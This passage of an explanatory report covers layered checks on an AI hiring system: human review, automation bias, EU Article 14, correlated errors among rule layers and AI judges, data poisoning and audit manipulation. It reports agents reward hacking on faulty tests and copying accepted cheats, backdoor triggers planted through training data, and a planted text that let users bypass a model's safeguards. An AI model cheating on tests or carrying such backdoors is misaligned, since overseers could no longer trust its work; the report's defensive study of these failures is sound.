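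People can also make a process fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared manual searches, AI matching and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters produced lists of candidates that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and the more they deliberated, the fairer the lists became. The study covers only one platform and one kind of bias, but unlike the résumé experiment, it provides evidence from real recruiting.

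On the other side, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations tended to end up with worse hires. The review doesn't conclude that less human discretion is always better, and employers shouldn't either. The quality of hires also doesn't show whether the rejections were fair.

The strongest argument against relying on people is how organisations behave once a reviewer is in place. EDPS warns that they may skip proper testing because they expect the reviewer to catch the errors, and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. In Poland, job-centre advisers could officially change how an algorithm classified unemployed people, but some managers discouraged or forbade it. The employer has good reason to keep its recruiters, since they can find faults that no check anticipated,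 but their presence doesn't justify accepting a worse hiring model.

### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems such as the employer's. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
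- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for hiring systems, the same as for the fundamental rights assessment.

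The article doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer has to catch. An inspector can see that a "stop" button exists, but would need an experiment to learn whether recruiters stop the right decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with this requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide systems and those that use them.

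Awareness of an AI's bias may not achieve much by itself. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants which AI took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The participants still followed it as often as the other AI.

### Making human review work better

Recruiters can judge an application before they see the system's verdict. EDPS recommends that auditors consider this order, which some radiologists already use, because it can reduce automation bias. But the employer's queue contains only applications that the system rejected, so recruiters know the verdict before opening a file. The employer could mix in applications that the system accepted and reveal its verdict only after recruiters have recorded their own.

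*Planted cases* show how many bad decisions recruiters miss. Airport security software adds fake weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether they spotted them. The employer could add 100 deliberately bad rejections to the queue each year, which would take about 17 hours. The software must never send the letters for these cases. If recruiters approved 25 of them, their miss rate would be about 25%, with a plausible range of 18% to 34%. The planted cases should include subtle errors as well as obvious ones such as wrong dates, or the measured miss rate will be too low.

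The employer can use the same planted cases to set a sensible limit on workload. If recruiters catch most of them in their first fifteen files of the day and few after that, the limit should be about fifteen files a day. The drop after 50 requests in Anthropic's study doesn't apply directly here, because approving a command takes seconds and reading an application takes ten minutes.

Disagreeing with the system should also be as easy as agreeing. Beck and colleagues found that when people had to type in the right figure themselves, they reported fewer errors but also made fewer unnecessary corrections. In hiring, however, a missed error deprives an applicant of a chance at a job, while an unnecessary correction takes some of a recruiter's time. If approving a rejection takes one click and overturning it takes a paragraph, the form pushes recruiters towards the worse mistake. The employer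 can instead ask for a one-line reason for either decision.

Explaining AI advice can make its errors more harmful. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and wrong advice did more damage when it came with a simple, easy-to-read explanation. Showing recruiters the passage in the application that supposedly supports the rejection may be safer than showing them a confident summary of why the applicant is unsuitable.

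For the nursing post, two recruiters could judge each rejection without seeing each other's answer. If the second saw the first's verdict, she might defer to it, as people defer to a machine. Having two recruiters judge every hold would double the 308 hours, so most employers will want to do so only for decisions they can't undo.

These measures may not work with a particular group of recruiters. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* suggests comparing people who work alone, people who see an AI's prediction, and people who see both the prediction and a rationale linked to evidence. The employer could divide its planted cases among these three arrangements. It should count the misses separately for each job and applicant group, because recruiters may trust the system more about some people than about others.

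## Whether the layers fail together

The estimate that only 6 of the employer's 500 bad rejections get past all three automated checks comes from multiplying the checks' miss rates. This method is accurate only if the checks' errors are independent.

If the misses overlap completely, the rule and the judge miss the same 100 rejections, and the detector misses those 100 and another 50. All 100 then go out without a recruiter seeing them, and the three checks together catch no more than the rule would alone. Each check has the same miss rate as before, so the employer can't learn from testing each check separately whether 6 or 100 rejections will go out unseen.

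### An experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers hoped the versions would fail independently because different teams had written them.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

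Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the errors were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from both universities shared faults, so the students' classes don't explain the overlap. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. The student with the most experience in this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as the others.

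Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that such systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but can still be useful.

A recent replication supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write programs from the same specification, and 48 passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with a prediction of 115. But groups of three programs deciding by majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs.

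### Cases that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written separately can still fail together, because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Their failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

The same applies to checks. Suppose 100 of the employer's bad rejections are hard to recognise, perhaps because they involve foreign diplomas or unusual careers, and the other 400 are easy:

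| | 100 hard cases | 400 easy cases | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule misses | 60 | 40 | 100 (20%) |
| AI judge misses | 60 | 40 | 100 (20%) |
| Detector misses | 70 | 80 | 150 (30%) |
| All three miss | 25 | 1 | 26 (5.2%) |

Although the checks' errors are independent within each group of cases, 26 bad rejections now get through instead of 6. Almost all of them are hard cases, of which all three checks miss about 25% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7). The three layers therefore protect applicants with foreign diplomas or unusual careers much less than the overall figure suggests.

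Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for how often the builder of a piece of software introduces a flaw that the tester then misses. It multiplies the two rates and adds a correction for overlap. The same reasoning gives the joint miss rate of two checks:

$$P_{\text{joint}} = m_1 m_2 + \text{Cov}(m_1(x), m_2(x))$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the checks' overall miss rates, and the covariance measures how far the cases that are hard for one check are also hard for the other. For the rule and the AI judge in the table, the covariance is 0.04, so they jointly miss 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.04, or 8% of cases. That is twice the 4% given by multiplying their miss rates. The covariance can also be negative, if each check tends to catch the cases the other tends to miss, and the joint miss rate is then lower than multiplication gives.

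### Measuring rules and AI judges together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) measured how much such checks overlap. It tested five layers on 1,119 labelled actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's database. For 560 of these actions, the correct response was to block them. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text of the action, and the other four were AI judges.

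Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For two layers, that is the square root of their product. The formula works because *n* independent layers that each missed a share *g* would jointly miss *g*ⁿ.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have stopped. The rule layer missed 13.4%.

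| Pair | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = 1.3 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 = 2.1 |

The second judge added about a third of a layer, and all four judges together counted as fewer than two layers. The rule layer and one judge together counted as slightly more than two. By the same formula, the employer's three checks count as 3 layers if 6 bad rejections get through, 2 if 26 do, and 1.1 if 100 do.

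### Counting holds

The table counts a hold as a catch, but a held action is stopped only if a person then stops it. One of Yang's judges held 47 of the 560 bad actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those holds counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses, so the counting rule could make it look like the best judge or an ordinary one. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the rule, and each time the judge looked better when holds counted as catches.

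The right rule depends on what happens after the hold. The employer's recruiters wrongly approve 20% of the bad rejections they review, so counting every hold as a catch would overstate how many bad rejections its checks stop. The employer should report the joint miss rate before and after the recruiters' decisions.

### Why a more accurate layer may add nothing

The employer needs to know how many bad decisions each check catches that the others miss, which a check's own accuracy doesn't show. Yang measured this by adding different layers to groups of three judges, and counted holds as misses.

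One set of extra rules, for cloud computing, cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the layer caught no more of the judges' misses than before. Nearly all the actions it newly caught were ones that every judge had already caught.

A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of bad actions when used alone. For each group of judges, it still caught two or three bad actions that the group had let through. The original rule layer caught between 17 and 28 of these missed actions, depending on the group, while a fourth judge caught between 0 and 13.

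An employer that chose its next layer by accuracy alone would probably have picked the fourth judge. Accuracy still matters, since the crude list added far less than the better rules did. A useful extra layer has to work differently from the others and be good at the cases that matter.

### How far Yang's results apply

People or AI models wrote the study's test actions, and nobody was trying to get past all the layers at once. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them and also try to fool the judge. Yang also built the rule layer, and had added rules after some of the test actions exposed gaps.

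The rules did much worse on 87 bad actions from areas they weren't designed for, missing 53% of them. A check that misses half the cases offers limited protection even if its errors are independent of the other layers' errors. On another research team's collection, every layer missed most of the dangerous actions. When a rule layer was paired with a judge, their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

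The estimate of 2.1 layers is based on only seven joint misses, and the true figure could plausibly be from 1.7 to 2.5. Yang found no correlation between the rules' errors and the judges', but couldn't establish that the two kinds of error were independent. The finding that AI judges share errors is better supported, because other researchers have replicated it on very different tasks.

### Models from different companies

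An AI judge bought from a different company than the one that made the employer's hiring model is less independent than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched only a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

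Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They then simulated 20 employers, each of which picked one of the models at random and interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers' choices had been unrelated. Some of that 20% were presumably unsuitable for the job, so they weren't necessarily all treated unfairly.

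Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The correction for near-identical test cases also works here, and gives

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

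independent votes. More models with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Giving better judges more weight barely helped. Many of the questions also divided the 100 people, so some of the models' "errors" are debatable.

Yang found similar results for checks on actions. A judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shared errors with judges from OpenAI and Anthropic about as much as Anthropic's models did with each other.

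One likely reason is that companies train their models on much of the same public text. Shared instructions can also cause shared errors. Suppose the employer asks for "relevant experience" in its written criteria without saying whether unpaid work counts. The hiring model and the judge may both dismiss an applicant's two years of volunteering in a hospice, even if different companies made them. Ron and colleagues traced many of their programs' shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

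The employer should therefore clarify its criteria before it pays for another judge. If it still needs another layer, a check that works differently is usually better than a similar model from another company.

### Checks that see one another's verdicts

Checks can also lose their independence if one receives another's result. A judge that reads "layer 1 found no problem" may review the decision less carefully or treat the earlier verdict as permission.

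The best evidence that AI agents respond to approval in this way comes from programming. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited cheating by writing code just to pass that test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated anyway. In teams, 94% of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

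Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than afterwards. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% who copied one labelled "accepted".

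Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. The agents were also doing the work rather than checking it, so the study is only indirect evidence of how an AI judge would behave. But hiding the verdicts takes almost no effort, because each of the employer's checks can write its verdict to the log without being able to read the others'.

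The employer should also be careful about showing its AI judge old decisions as examples. If one of them is a bad rejection that someone approved, the judge may learn to approve others like it. In Vaid's study, a note saying that an audit had reversed the approval cut copying only from 96% to 68%. Deleting the bad example is probably safer than adding a note, though Vaid didn't test this.

Recruiters have the same weakness. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's assessment before forming a view is no longer independent of it, which is another reason for recruiters to record their own judgement first.

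### Layers of alignment methods

Developers of advanced AI use several *alignment methods*, which are meant to make a system act as its developers intend. OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe defence in depth as part of their approach to safety.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the risk of all these methods failing at once depends heavily on whether their failures are correlated. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures coincide completely, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than using a single method that fails 1% of the time.

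They examined seven methods. Three of them train a model on feedback, which comes from people, from another AI system, or from a supervisor weaker than the model itself. The other four are:

- *debate*, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge
- *representation engineering*, which adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty
- *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that explains and predicts things but has no goals of its own
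- *iterated amplification*, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then uses the results to train a stronger one

The table shows when Dung and Mai think each method might fail:

| Condition | Three feedback methods | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept higher costs or weaker performance | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
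| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | Yes, unless people give the feedback | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes the model behave badly in general | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
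| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The three feedback methods are relatively easy to use, but they might fail under almost all the same conditions, so combining them may add little safety. Debate and representation engineering share only the last of these conditions. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining those two, although it is still uncertain whether debate works in practice.

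The table records two researchers' tentative judgements and doesn't show how likely any failure is. Two methods can also be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same occasion. Yang's counts are much better evidence of overlap, but nobody can collect 560 examples of an AI catastrophe. For failures too rare or too serious to count, reasoning about shared causes may be the best available method.

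The employer can make a similar table before it has any data. Its rows might include "the application is badly translated" and "the applicant's record is wrong". A wrong record would defeat both the rule and the judge if they use the same record. A possible new layer that would still work where the existing ones fail is a good one to test first.

### Measuring the employer's own layers

The employer can then measure the overlap directly:

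1. Collect bad rejections, labelled by people who haven't seen any check's verdict.
2. Run every check on every case, even if the first one objects, and record each verdict.
3. Count the cases that all the checks miss.
4. Read those cases and look for a common cause.
5. Add the layer that catches the most of them without holding too many good decisions.

The employer should draw its test cases from a random sample of all the rejections the system proposes. If it used only bad rejections that its checks had held, the joint miss rate would be zero no matter how often the checks fail together. About one in twenty proposed rejections is bad, so finding 200 bad ones would mean reading about 4,000 applications, which would take roughly 670 hours. A smaller employer could read 1,000 to find about 50 bad rejections and write another 150 itself. It should report the results for real and invented cases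 separately, because invented cases are often easier.

Suppose the employer finds 200 real cases. The rule misses 40, the judge 40 and the detector 60, as expected. If these misses were independent, all three would be expected to miss two or three of the same cases, but the employer finds ten. That is 5%, or about 25 bad rejections a year, with a plausible range of 12 to 45.

Six of the ten are carers whom the system rejected for gaps in their employment. The employer should first find out why the hiring model rejects them, since correcting the prompt could prevent these rejections altogether. If it still needs another layer, it can compare two options:

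| Possible new layer | Bad rejections it misses alone | Joint misses it catches |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge from another company | 20 of 200 | 1 of 10 |
| Rule that holds any rejection based on an employment gap | 170 of 200 | 6 of 10 |

The rule adds far more, even though it looks much worse on its own. The employer should confirm this on new cases, because a rule written to fit ten examples may not work as well on others.

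It should also run both options on good rejections. Overlap helps here, because a good rejection that three checks hold needs only one review. The three existing checks would hold about 1,355 good rejections a year if their false alarms were independent, but only 475 if the false alarms coincided completely. A new layer therefore adds little work if most of its false alarms are on cases that recruiters already read.

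The overlap measurement applies only to the model versions the employer tested. In 50 of 112 batches for one of Yang's judges, the supplier used a different model from the one requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each response. The employer should record that name with every verdict and measure the overlap again when the name changes.

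## Protecting the checks from corrupted data

Every check compares a decision with some information. If that information is wrong, a check can work exactly as designed and still approve a bad decision. The cause may be an accident, such as software misreading a date, or someone may have altered or selected the data on purpose. Which checks still work depends mainly on where the bad data is:

| Where the bad data is | How it may show | A check that still works |
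|---|---|---|
| Training data | The system repeats an old bias, or misbehaves only in rare circumstances | People judging new cases by written criteria; fixed limits on what the system can do |
| Test data | Results are much better on old tests than on new ones, or every check "misses" the same cases | A new test set that the reviewers collect and label |
| Facts about one person | Often not at all, unless the person complains | Comparison with a separately obtained source |
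| Evidence given to reviewers | The sample doesn't resemble the full records | A sample that the reviewers draw themselves |

Wrong facts about one person are especially easy to miss, because the system and its checks usually read the same record.

### One wrong date passes three layers

Suppose Grace Okafor applies to the invented employer for a nursing job that requires three years' experience. Her CV says she started at her hospital in March 2016. The employer's online form fills itself in from her uploaded CV but misreads the year as 2026, and she doesn't notice. The hiring model proposes to reject her for having less than a year's experience.

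The rule compares the model's reading with the form and finds 2026 in both. The AI judge looks for evidence of the stated reason and finds it in the form. The statistical detector flags nothing unusual, because the employer has always rejected nurses with so little experience. A recruiter who read the same form would probably agree, and all four layers would then have approved a rejection based on one misread digit.

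Suppose 40 of the employer's 500 bad rejections come from copying errors like this. The three automated checks miss all 40, however good they are. Even if their errors on the other 460 are independent, they miss about 6 of those, so about 46 bad rejections get through. Another check that reads the form might catch some of the 6 but none of the 40.

Measuring the layers might not reveal this either. If the people who label the test cases also work from the form, they will mark Okafor's rejection as correct, and it will count as a success for every layer.

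A second source helps only if the same mistake couldn't have affected it:

| Second source | Catches the copying error? | Catches a false date on the CV itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Another AI model reading the same form | No | No |
| The original CV | Yes | No |
| The applicant, asked to confirm the date | Yes, if she replies | Only if it was an honest mistake |
| The public register of nurses | Probably | Probably |

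The employer could check the register before rejecting any nurse for lack of experience. Okafor's entry shows that she qualified in 2016. That doesn't prove she has worked since then, so the check should pause the rejection instead of overturning it. A recruiter then opens the CV and sees the right date.

Most jobs have no register, so for those the employer could send each applicant the fact that counted against them and allow a week for corrections. If 3% of 10,000 applicants replied, recruiters would need about 50 hours to read the replies, at ten minutes each. Some applicants won't reply, so the employer should also compare a random sample of forms with the original CVs.

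### Votes and medians

When several sources report on the same fact, the employer can take the majority answer. If up to *f* of them may be corrupted, it needs at least 2*f* + 1 sources so that the sound ones are always a majority. For example, it needs three sources if one may be corrupted, and five if two may be.

The employer needs fewer sources if it only wants to detect a problem. If at most *f* sources are corrupted, at least one of *f* + 1 sources is sound and will disagree with a false answer from the others. Two sources are therefore enough to deal with one corrupted source, as long as the employer holds the decision when they disagree and a recruiter can find out which is right.

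Relying on the majority of several sources works only if the sources become corrupted separately. Suppose each source has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, a majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time with three sources and 0.9% of the time with five. But if all five copy their date from the same form, they will all be wrong 10% of the time. The employer should count the separate origins of the information, not the checks that use it.

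Medians resist bad data for a similar reason. Suppose a recruiter spends 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12 minutes on nine files. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 10 minutes. If she leaves the last file open over a weekend, the software may record 3,900 minutes instead of 12. The mean jumps to 442 minutes, but the median is still 10.

One false value can move a mean by any amount. The median of nine values stays within the range of the true ones unless at least five of the nine are false. Statistics that resist false values in this way are called *robust statistics*.

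Medians can also hide real problems. If four of nine disabled applicants wait months for a reply, the median wait may look normal. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a related trade-off in training a model. Capping extreme values limits the influence of false data, but also discards some of what the model could have learned from rare, genuine cases. The employer can use medians to describe what usually happens, but someone should read the extreme cases before discarding them.

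### Provenance records and file fingerprints

A *provenance record* shows where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. For Okafor's start date, it would list her CV, the software version that copied the date, the time of copying, and anyone who edited the date afterwards. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, extend such records from the source data to the decision and its effects.

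The record wouldn't have prevented the mistake, but it makes the repair much easier. Once a recruiter finds one misread date, the employer can list every application that the same software version handled and check those too.

A *file fingerprint*, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Changing one digit in the file produces a different code. The employer can use fingerprints in four steps:

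1. Calculate the fingerprint as soon as the file arrives.
2. Store it somewhere that the people who can edit the file can't reach.
3. Calculate it again before using the file.
4. If the two codes differ, stop and find out what changed.

A matching fingerprint shows that the file hasn't changed since step 1, but not that it was correct then. If the employer fingerprinted Okafor's form after the software had filled in the wrong date, the fingerprint would still match.

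Records also need to cover products from other companies. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 audit requirements drawn from earlier research. The researchers showed these to 128 practitioners and, based on their comments, added one on external components and supply chains. An employer using the CV-reading software, for example, could review its hiring model for months without thinking to test the form.

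### Bias and poisoning in training data

Training data can be an accurate record of bad decisions. Suppose 300 of 1,000 carers who applied were qualified, but recruiters accepted only 100 of them. A model that copied the recruiters perfectly would score 100% when tested against their decisions, even though it would reject 200 qualified carers. To find the problem, people have to judge a sample of the applications again by written criteria, without seeing what the recruiters decided.

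In *data poisoning*, someone deliberately plants false or harmful examples in the training data. A poisoned model may behave normally until a particular phrase or situation comes up. Language models are vulnerable to this because their developers train them on huge amounts of text from the public web.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of a model's training text. Many researchers had assumed so, which would make large models difficult to attack. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They planted documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

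About 250 planted documents were enough at every model size, though 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The number of planted documents mattered much more than their share, so more clean text didn't protect the larger models.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect would survive the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant. Later studies disagree on whether it does. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that some text planted on web pages would get past data filters, but that later training weakened its effect, especially in larger models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that planted behaviour survived clean later training and was stronger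 in larger models.

The two teams planted different kinds of behaviour, which may explain the disagreement. Both used models much smaller than today's leading ones. *SilentCall* (2026) found that in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further for a particular job, the number of bad examples also matters more than their share of the data. Fine-tuning is closer to the employer's situation, because the supplier may fine-tune a model on data from many customers.

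Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal poisoning. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on tests of general ability. Reading a random sample of the training data is a good way to estimate how often common errors occur, but it is unlikely to turn up a few planted documents. If 250 are hidden among 100 million, someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one.

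*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defences at three stages. Developers can remove suspicious examples before training, limit their influence during training, or look for signs of poisoning in the finished model.

Poisoned examples are hard to remove when they look ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. Graf and colleagues suggest using provenance instead. They would treat text as riskier if it comes from pages that anyone can add to, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what someone has added.

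Scanning finished models looks more promising. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. That is a good result for the kind of poisoning tested, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the formula for clean test results, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

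*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends combining several defences, including auditable records of training data and monitoring after release. It also describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher planted text that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek's R1 model and allowed users to bypass the model's safeguards.

The employer can't inspect the web text its hiring model was trained on, but it can ask the supplier where the fine-tuning data came from and who could change it. It should also rely on protections that work regardless of how the model behaves, such as withholding permissions from the model and using fixed rules.

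### Wrong labels and leaked questions

Wrong labels do the most damage to a test when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose the employer has people label 4,000 proposed rejections, of which 200 are actually bad. If they get 2% of each kind wrong, they will label 4 bad rejections as sound and 76 sound ones as bad. The test set will then contain 272 rejections labeled bad, more than a quarter of which are sound.

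A good check will correctly let most of those 76 through, but the test will count each one as a miss. Because every good check will do the same, the layers will also seem to fail together far more often than they do. The employer might then pay for a new layer to catch mistakes that don't exist.

A second person should therefore re-label all 272 from the original documents, which would take about 45 hours. If the second person also makes mistakes 2% of the time, and on different cases, only one or two of the 76 errors will remain. The employer should also re-label a random sample of the rejections that the first person called sound. If it re-labels only the cases that make its checks look bad, the corrected results will overstate how well the checks work.

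Even widely used benchmarks have had wrong answers and leaked ones. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that AI companies used for more than a year to compare their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended a different benchmark. OpenAI had audited 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

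That is about 82 of the 500 problems. If no correct solution could pass any of them, a model could honestly score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A score above 84% might then show only that the model had seen the answers. OpenAI compared this exposure to giving students the questions and solutions before an exam. Independent research group Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

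The same thing could happen to the employer if it sent its supplier 200 labelled applications while setting up the system and later tested the system on them. Reviewers can avoid this by collecting their own test set:

1. Choose applications that arrived after the supplier finished training the model.
2. Label them from the original documents, without seeing the system's verdicts.
3. Keep the applications and labels off the supplier's computers until the test.
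4. Treat the applications as leaked once the supplier's system has processed them, and collect new ones for the next test.

Suppose the system judges 190 of the 200 old applications correctly but only 150 of 200 new ones. Leakage is a likely explanation, but the new applications may be harder. The employer can ask recruiters who have seen neither set to judge both. If the recruiters do equally well on the two sets, the employer has good reason to distrust the old result.

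### When a company chooses the evidence

An auditor who asks a company for "a representative sample" leaves the company free to pick a flattering one. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied how much bias a company could hide this way. They built samples that made a biased system look fairer, then used seven statistical tests to compare each sample with the full data.

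In one set of US income data, the true impact ratio was 0.67. A sample of a tenth of the records could have a ratio of 0.95 and still pass every test. With a fifth of the records, the highest ratio that passed every test was 0.84, which still satisfies the four-fifths rule. Deception was much harder in a set with a true ratio of 0.32, where the best small sample reached only 0.35 and the researchers found no larger sample that improved the ratio undetected.

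These results are for a company that knows which tests it will face, so a less prepared one would probably do worse. But the tests required access to the full data, which many auditors don't have. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors use larger samples and several different tests, and avoid letting the company choose the sample.

A company can also change its answers once it knows which cases an auditor is looking at. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the terms Japanese regulators were using to search its public ad library for scam adverts, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then made the platform look much better than it was.

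A company may need to change very few results to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor tests a system on 200 people from each of two groups, and the gap between their selection rates is one percentage point above the limit. Changing one person's result moves that group's rate by half a point, so the company can pass by changing two of the 400 results.

Godinot and colleagues propose that the company answer a much larger set of cases before the auditor chooses which ones to examine. A cryptographic method then lets the auditor look up the chosen answers without revealing which they are. The auditor also plants some cases with known answers. If the company changes *m* of *n* answers, and each of *k* planted cases has a chance *q* of going unrecognised, the chance of catching it is

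$$1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

With five planted cases and *q* at 0.8, the auditor has only a 2% chance of noticing two changes among 400 answers. If the company had to answer 2,000 cases, the paper's formula suggests it would change about 220 answers to be 95% sure of passing. The auditor would then have a 37% chance of catching it. The formula is cautious, so a company willing to take more risk could change fewer answers.

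In the paper's calculations for three real datasets, hiding the chosen cases often roughly doubled the chance of detection. It helped much less when one group was very small. When the smallest group made up 8% of the data, even 50 planted cases rarely exposed the company.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows that if the company controls the auditor's only source, the auditor can't detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness threshold. The auditor then learns only how the company answers auditors, which may differ from how it answers everyone else. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers auditors who know something about what honest answers should look like. Such an auditor can catch a company giving implausible answers, provided the company doesn't know what the auditor knows.

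The employer's outside expert can apply these ideas without any cryptography. She first asks for a fingerprint of the complete decision log, then chooses application numbers at random and inspects those cases in the log. If the log no longer matches its fingerprint, she knows someone has changed it since she asked.

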